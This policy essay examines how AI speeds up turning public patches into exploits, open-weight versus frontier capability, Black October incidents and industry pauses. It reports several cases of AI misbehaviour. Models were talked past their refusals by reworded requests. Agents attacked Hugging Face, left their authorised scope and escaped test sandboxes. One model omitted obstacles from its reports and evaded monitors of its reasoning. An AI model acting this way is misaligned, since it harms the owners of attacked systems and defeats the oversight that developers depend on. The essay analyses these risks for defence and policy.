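Working backwards from a repair to an attack used to take skilled people a long time. In 2020 the security company Mandiant studied 25 flaws that attackers had exploited after a repair was available, and 16 of them were first exploited a month or more after the repair. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on recent repairs to see how much AI changes this. One of them, Mythos Preview, built 8 working attacks from 18 repairs to Firefox, and 8 from 21 repairs to the Windows kernel, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows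 source code.

The repairs to Firefox had been public for a median of 19 days before users received them. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that the model could have had its first working attack 18 days before the repaired browser came out. The test ran one Firefox component by itself rather than the complete browser, so a real attack would have been harder. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, built only two of the Firefox attacks with its safeguards off, and only Mythos succeeded fully on Windows.

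Less than five months after that study, Epoch AI showed that an open-weight model could do something similar. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information public when each new version of Firefox came out. The model succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The model ran through outside providers, including Z.ai, and none refused or flagged the work.

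The low cost is partly misleading, because Epoch had spent over $100,000 on preparation and failed attempts. Its attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also depended on a separate flaw that was not yet public. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so the next attack should be harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome, even though Epoch had spent about as much on Chrome as on Firefox. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

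The study is still bad news for anyone who counts on the lag, because Firefox is among the fastest programs at getting repairs to users. It updates itself, and Mozilla now releases a new version every week. Repairs to other software take much longer to reach users. In mid-October, Linux developers published a repair for a flaw that could let an outsider take over a server without logging in. Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux to businesses, had still not released it to customers on October 31. The researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw signs that somebody was searching for them, though Hackaday had not yet seen large-scale attacks.

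Developers can narrow the gap by keeping a repair private until they are ready to release it, as Ament and colleagues advise. That is awkward for open-source projects, where people normally discuss and check changes in public. It also doesn't help users who are slow to install the update.

Those users now have far more to install. Microsoft repaired over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, according to the October 23 edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The previous record, set in September, was nearly 1,000, itself about ten times the normal monthly load. Microsoft credits AI for the increase. An administrator who tests each update before installing it cannot keep up, but may not have to treat them all as urgent. Only 26 of Microsoft's flaws had appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws so far that year, and an administrator can start with those. But attackers with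 a cheap model might start exploiting the other flaws faster than they are added to the list.

### The warnings of April and what happened next

When Anthropic announced Mythos, the company and several commentators warned of harm if anyone could use such a model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got it, and thezvi expected "chaos". Anthropic wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

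Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. About a month later, Nathan Lambert wrote that the model had reached Mythos's level and that little had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. He thought security incidents would have increased, but that this would have looked like an acceleration rather than a new kind of danger.

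Lambert's comparison depends on GLM-5.3 being as good as Mythos, and it probably was not. Barry's estimate of the lag would put its hacking skill on par with that of closed models from January or February 2026. Mythos came out in April and was far ahead of the trend. If Barry is right, the quiet September shows that people could download a model about as skilled as Opus 4.6 without disaster, which is a weaker claim than Lambert's. A month is also very little time for criminals to adopt a new model and for their victims to notice.

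In mid-October, serious security problems began to appear so quickly that people called the month "Black October". The PHP flaws were among them. Hacktron later checked what had happened in each case:

| Incident | Repaired or contained | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP | October 21 | Widespread attempts; one campaign took over 24 firewalls |
| A flaw in Brotli, Google's compression software | October 21 | On the US government's list of exploited flaws; few public details |
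| Four flaws in Plex, a media server program | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| A flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code | October 21 | None reported |
| Eight weak keys at eMudhra, which vouches for the identity of websites | October 17 | None confirmed |

There is little sign that open-weight models caused any of this. Calif found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's closed models, and Wiz found them with in-house models. The weak keys at eMudhra were the company's mistake, and anyone could have worked them out without AI since April 2025. In the campaign against the firewalls, investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. Hacktron does not attribute any break-in to an open-weight model.

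Closed models have a clearer record of helping criminals. Uren describes an investigation by the research group OALABS, which obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker gave vague instructions that showed little skill, and claimed to have permission for the work. The two models objected ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker got past the objection by rewording the request. Uren thinks the same person could now do as well with an open-weight Qwen model on a local machine.

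The lack of evidence that attackers use open-weight models is not very reassuring, because a criminal who runs one privately leaves no logs with a developer. OALABS could name the models only because it had the hacker's files. Victims may never find out that their attackers used an open-weight model.

Delays in installing fixes are a more plausible cause. Plex fixed its four flaws in early August, but attackers were exploiting them over two months later, in October. GitLab fixed another, earlier flaw on October 12, and someone used it to target the Linux project Alpine on October 20 and 21. In the eMudhra case, Chrome blocked the bad keys within two hours of the report and Mozilla within three, but Hackaday expected the problem to last much longer in programs other than browsers.

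In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He expected an expensive change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. He still thought finding a flaw was only one of several steps an attacker needs. For example, someone who can attack Firefox must also get people to visit a particular website.

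The figures so far support his milder position. Cloudflare saw millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, but the PHP Foundation said on October 24 that it knew of no successes. The 24 firewalls came to light two days later. Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. It is hard to tell whether the other 440 were never of much use to attackers or somebody repaired them in time. Defence can also disrupt services even when nobody breaks in. The British government took 32 services offline in October, mostly as a precaution while it installed the PHP repairs.

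None of this properly tests the April warnings, because the strongest open-weight model during Black October was still weaker than Mythos. Ament and colleagues cited early test results suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in early November, might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If criminals can download a model as good as Mythos and the number of successful attacks barely rises over the following year, Lambert will have been right about the effect on attacks as well as the timing.

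### Biology is slower

The corresponding steps take longer in biology, and AI can shorten even fewer of them. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. Most people waited until 2021 or later for a dose. A guardian that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only days out of almost eleven months, because the rest went on clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution. With a five-month lag, an attacker's virus could spread for half a year before the first dose was ready.

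A vaccine also works against only one disease or a few related ones, so defenders may not be able to start work on one until they know which disease they face. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, which Toner suggests, help against many different pathogens. These measures also take more than a few months, because governments have to pass laws, persuade DNA suppliers in other countries to follow them, and pay factories to make equipment that may sit in a warehouse for years. But governments can start before a dangerous frontier model exists. In biology, the useful period is therefore Toner's buffer, which begins with a reliable forecast, rather than the lag between two models.

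Attackers face slow steps too. In a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site reported in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together simulated producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

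So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same models. Most importantly, the participants used models from mid-2025. If open-weight models trail in biology by about as much as they do in general ability, models as good as those were free to download by early 2026. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what a novice could have done with an open-weight model then, but not to what one can do with newer models.

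## Whether frontier developers can safely hold a lead

Repairs and vaccines are slow, which is a reason to want a longer lead. But widely available AI keeps improving, so the leading developers can stay ahead of it only by building more capable models, and they lost control of their agents in the summer of 2026 while testing such models. If they stop building until they can control the models they have, widely available AI will catch up and defenders will lose their advantage.

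Time the developer spends making a new model safe before sharing it also reduces the time defenders have to use it. Suppose the model is four months ahead of widely available AI. If the developer spends six weeks on safety work first, defenders have about eleven weeks left to find flaws and install fixes. If the developer shares it on the first day, defenders get the full four months, but with a system nobody understands yet.

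### What a pause costs

The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, so a four-month lead is 5 points. Suppose the followers keep improving at that pace whatever the leaders do. If the leaders stop, the followers catch up in four months and then overtake them. If the leaders slow to half their pace, the gap shrinks by 0.625 points a month and closes in eight months.

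Now suppose that followers improve only by copying, and that they close the gap at a rate of 25% a month. With a gap of 5 points they gain 1.25 points a month, the same as the leaders, so the gap stays constant. If the leaders stop, the gap after *t* months is

5 × e<sup>−t/4</sup>

points. The followers get closer and closer to the leaders' level but never pass it. If the leaders halve their pace, the gap shrinks towards 2.5 points and stays there. It is still a four-month lead, because the leaders now take four months to gain 2.5 points.

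| What the leaders do | How the floor rises | Lead after 4 months | Lead after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their pace | Either way | 5 points | 5 points |
| Halve their pace | By itself | 2.5 | 0 |
| Halve their pace | Only by copying | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Stop | By itself | 0 | Followers 5 points ahead |
| Stop | Only by copying | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The floor would probably rise without help from the frontier, though more slowly, so the real result should lie between the results of the two assumptions. The starting lead may also be larger. Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, which would take 6.4 months to close if the leaders stopped and the floor kept rising at its current pace.

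The calculation treats the leading companies as one, although a pause at one company doesn't stop the others. It assumes smooth progress, but capability rises in steps, and it uses a general index, although the lead in hacking may be different. It also leaves out the margin that a guardian needs. If the guardian has to be 2 points better than the attacker, a 5-point lead is enough for only 2.4 months of a complete pause, not four. However, a company that has paused training can keep using its best model to find flaws, and the repairs remain useful after the lead has gone.

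### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under a policy like that, a company would not pause in a close race, even though that is when several companies are reaching the same dangerous capability.

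OpenAI paused several times that year even though the race was close. In early August it delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the company also paused training for a little over two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. In late September it again stopped training its most capable models after more incidents with its agents. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* says that training resumed in October, with stronger protections and no internet access for the models.

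OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. About two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, had problems of its own. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi, discusses the system card, OpenAI's published safety report on the model. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading programs that monitor its written reasoning. It is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. The newer model therefore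 renewed OpenAI's lead but was harder to supervise in some respects.

### Amodei's extra year or two

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because companies were using it to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of badly aligned agents. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

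He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

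Amodei does not want to stop training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones they had then. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes safety research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

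The extra year Amodei wants is much longer than the lead. Suppose that at the current pace the frontier will reach the critical level in a year and the floor will reach it four months later. If the leaders halve their pace, they will take two years to get there, but a floor that rises independently of them will still get there in month 16. The slowdown will then have delayed the capability by only four months, and the capability will first arrive in a model that anyone can download. If the leaders slow down alone and the floor does not depend on them, they can never gain more time than the floor's lag behind the frontier.

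Amodei's plan therefore needs either a longer lag or an agreement that also covers the followers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. If those measures raised the lag to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress expects without copying, slowing down could gain the leaders one year but not two.

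Other industry leaders welcomed the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The two governments whose agreement would matter most were hostile. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

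### The waiting period

Amodei published a second part on November 30. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

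He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier company, with an agency able to extend it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated how much each measure would delay two future milestones. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are median results from his group's model, with wide uncertainty:

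| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

He projects that the six-week pretraining delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because pretraining is only one part of the work and Anthropic's researchers could keep improving their methods while they waited. He thinks this estimate is slightly low.

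Olle Häggström, a mathematician who thinks the companies should stop altogether, found the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he optimistically assumes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of self-improvement and the point of greatest danger. Six waits would add 84 days, far less than Amodei's year or two.

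Frontier developers may be able to observe a waiting period without losing much of their lead over the floor. METR reported in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If this eventually raised the frontier's pace from 15 points a year to 30 while the floor's stayed at 15, the lead would grow by 1.25 points every month. A rule that removed only the extra speed would keep the lead at 5 points, so the companies could halve the frontier's pace before the floor began to catch up. But followers can also use AI in their own research, and Z.ai already had agents build some of the workspaces in which it trained GLM-5.3.

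Lifland agrees with Amodei that waiting periods are promising, but disagrees about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without falling behind.

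Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the United States has more room to pause than Amodei allows, and doubts that China would push the frontier forward much on its own if it caught up. This view matches the copying assumption in the table, in which followers approach the leaders and stop. If thezvi is right, a long American pause would give up most of the lead but still delay the next dangerous capability. If he is wrong, the pause would only change who reaches that capability first.

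### Did any pause shorten the lead?

No pause in 2026 had a measurable effect on the frontier's lead over the floor. If every leading company had stopped all work for two weeks in August, the frontier would have lost about 0.6 points on Epoch's index, or 1.7 points if the stop had lasted six weeks. Single scores on the index are uncertain by several points, so neither loss would have been detectable.

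On Artificial Analysis's main index, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one instead grew from 12 points in October to 18 in early December. Some developers kept releasing models while their rivals paused, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, during its own pretraining delay. By late November, according to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Fable on Epoch's index. So OpenAI had paused twice and shelved a model without falling behind its main rival, though nobody can check whether it would have been ahead without the pauses.

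Anthropic's delay could not have shown up in the record yet. If pretraining starts in January instead of November, the resulting model will probably come out later in 2027, and only then could outsiders look for a larger gap. Even then they would have to take Anthropic's word for the original date. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see the training begin. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company told investors about the delay in its stock-market filing of October 26, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

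The clearest admission that delay can sacrifice a lead came in October, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. He was describing Anthropic's lead over its competitors, though, not the lead that defenders have. Mythos existed throughout those months, so the delay did not lower the frontier, and from April Anthropic's partners were using the model to find flaws. Followers also could not train on its answers while it was kept from the public. Delaying a release can therefore preserve or even lengthen the defenders' lead, while delaying training shortens it.

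This makes delayed release the precaution that is much easier to reconcile with defending against widely available AI. But it does little about a model that escapes control before release, the danger that prompted most of OpenAI's pauses.

### How a lead disappears without a pause

In its October filing, Anthropic gave the theft of model weights as the reason for its delay. Such a theft would immediately end its lead over the thief. The company used the time to move more staff to security and monitoring, and says they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company's count does not show how many of those issues could have helped a thief reach the weights.

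Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much of the lead it used up. If a theft would wipe out the whole four-month lead, and all progress had stopped for six weeks, the delay would have used up about 34% of the lead. It would then have had to reduce the chance of a theft by about 34 percentage points to preserve more of the lead than it used up. If Lifland is right that the loss is really two or three days, a reduction of about 2 points is enough. A company that can improve its security while research continues should therefore usually do so, even if it cares only about staying ahead.

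Competition among the leading companies also threatens the lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was delaying. In the second essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. When one company slows down, the frontier as a whole stays ahead of the floor, so hospitals may be no worse off. But that company may lose customers and influence to one that takes fewer precautions, and managers at its rivals can see that risk.

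Competition also pushes developers to release new models quickly, which lets followers copy them sooner. In *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, the computer scientist Elbaum (2026) proposes giving the American military exclusive use of a new model before its public release. The Pentagon would place staff inside the leading companies to learn early about new models, and would pay the companies an "overmatch premium" for the revenue they lost by waiting.

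Sebastian Elbaum accepts that a rival could start copying the model within days of its release. But he says companies release new frontier models every four to six months, so the United States will be using the next generation by the time the rival finishes its copy. Exclusive military access therefore works only if the next generation always arrives on time, which would make it harder to slow down AI development. It also wouldn't help a water company, which would get the model at the same time as everyone else.

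Governments can also take a lead away from the people using it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to the Stimson Center, Fable 5 was Mythos with extra safeguards. When a request touched on computer security, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model called Opus 4.8 answered instead. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it switched models because it suspected distillation. After researchers complained, it apologised and made the switch visible.

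The export controls of June 12 then made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers. Until officials lifted the controls at the end of the month, anyone who had relied on Anthropic's best models had to fall back on Opus 4.8 or switch to another company. The frontier's capability, C(t), had not changed, but G(t), the capability of the guardian's own AI, had dropped overnight. Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2, which came out that month, could keep using it.

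The withdrawal shows a weakness in any defence that depends on one supplier's newest model. A hospital could protect itself by keeping a second supplier or an open-weight model ready. The Stimson Center adds that officials may have had political motives, because the government had recently clashed publicly with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Foreign governments saw that the United States could cut them off at any time, which gives them a reason to choose Chinese models.

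### A lead only in defence

Developers might avoid part of the dilemma by staying ahead only in the skills that defenders need, while general capability advances more slowly. The closest thing to a test of this is the model OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on November 5, 2026. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained further to find software flaws, confirm that an attacker could exploit them and help write repairs.

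GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5% of the tasks in ExploitGym, the collection of hacking tasks from the July incident. GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, the new model's predecessor, solved 32.1%. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber also beats Astra on most security tasks that Astra does not refuse, so refusals don't explain the whole difference. These are OpenAI's own results, but they suggest that a developer can extend its lead in one field without training a larger general model.

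There is also evidence that the model helps defenders. It found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had already searched with several earlier frontier models. It also built the 948 Linux attacks described in the previous section, and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* says 588 of the flaws involved were previously unknown. Reports differ on how many of the flaws were fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing the trade publication CyberScoop, says the owners patched them all, while Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says Mozilla had fixed many of the Firefox flaws.

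OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber on its own computers. In controlled tests, agents running it and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape from isolated environments and run code on the host machines. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. In this case, a stronger model made it safer to develop stronger models, because those environments are meant to contain the next agents.

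OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber keeps to its task. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, agents could reach a service that they had no permission to exploit. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the service in 0.07% of trials, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the safety instructions that OpenAI gives its deployed models, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked it.

A rate of 0.07% is still uncomfortable at the scale on which developers work. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages in July. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.07% chance of leaving its task, the chance that at least one did so would be

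1 − 0.9993<sup>1200</sup>,

or about 57%. The July agents were not independent, because most of those active on the message board joined the attack once others had begun. A single violation could therefore matter much more than the average suggests. A perfect score with safety instructions is also less than a guarantee. For example, if a model has no violations in 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

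The test may also have been too familiar to the model. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation built to resemble the July attack, so good results on a similar test don't show how the model would behave in a different situation. OpenAI is concerned that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, so it tries to make its tests realistic. In September it added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

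Even if GPT-6 Cyber always obeyed its users, it could be used for attack as well as defense. OpenAI rates it Critical for hacking, the same as Astra and one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber, because it can attack well-protected systems without human help. ExploitGym measures this ability, which defenders want because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. A stolen copy of the model would be just as useful to a criminal.

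The model is defensive because OpenAI controls who uses it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI set them up in August, Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level hacking filters, and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6 Cyber for more advanced work. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected Red customers. OpenAI monitors what these customers do and, for high-risk tools, accepts connections only from approved network addresses. Some security researchers complain that the limits on the Blue tier leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

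Specialising also doesn't remove the need for a general frontier model, since OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber from Astra. But it can postpone the need for a new one. A developer could spend several months training its existing model for defence, delay work on a successor, and lose little ground in computer security. Followers can do the same, as Z.ai did when it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on an attack test in about two months. The developer would also have to keep renewing a narrow lead, and each renewal produces a model that is better at hacking.

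### Who holds the lead

A developer that solved all these problems would still have AI that nobody else had. The Stimson Center argues that export controls, limited releases and heavy safeguards concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, which then decide who may use the best AI and which questions it will answer. Money and attention spent on restricting access also cannot go toward repairing old systems. The Trump administration, for example, proposed cutting $700 million from the federal civilian cybersecurity agency's budget in the same year that it tightened control over Mythos.

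The Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, because no earlier model had been like it. But it worries that restrictions could become routine if each new model is dangerous enough to justify another. A less scrupulous company could use the same reasoning to shut out competitors or control what users can learn.

Regulation could make this worse. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in response to Amodei's second essay that rules for frontier companies favour those that can afford large legal teams. He also objected that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. In June, officials had already used an emergency power over one company's products with little public explanation.

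Supporters of a lead can reply that a company can be ahead without keeping its model to itself. The strategy depends on defenders having better AI than attackers, so a company with a lead should share its model with as many defenders as it safely can. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and it has announced a $1 billion initiative for those who protect services such as power and water. OpenAI still chooses who gets in, but governments could limit that power by setting the admission rules in public and giving rejected applicants a way to appeal.

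The strategy also limits how large a lead anyone can justify. A guardian needs to exceed the floor by the margin *m*, and any lead beyond that gives the guardian's owner more power without being needed for defence. As the floor rises, a company could release older models more widely, because withholding them would no longer protect anyone. Having several leading companies also helps, since a customer refused by one can go to another.

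These limits depend on the lead staying small and on outsiders being able to see it. According to thezvi, the companies have not fully given evaluators the promised access because they also want to protect their trade secrets. If AI help doubled the pace of frontier progress while widely available AI kept improving at its current pace, a 5-point lead would grow to 20 points within a year. The extra 15 points would not make defenders who needed only 5 any safer, but they would make the company that owned the model far more powerful.
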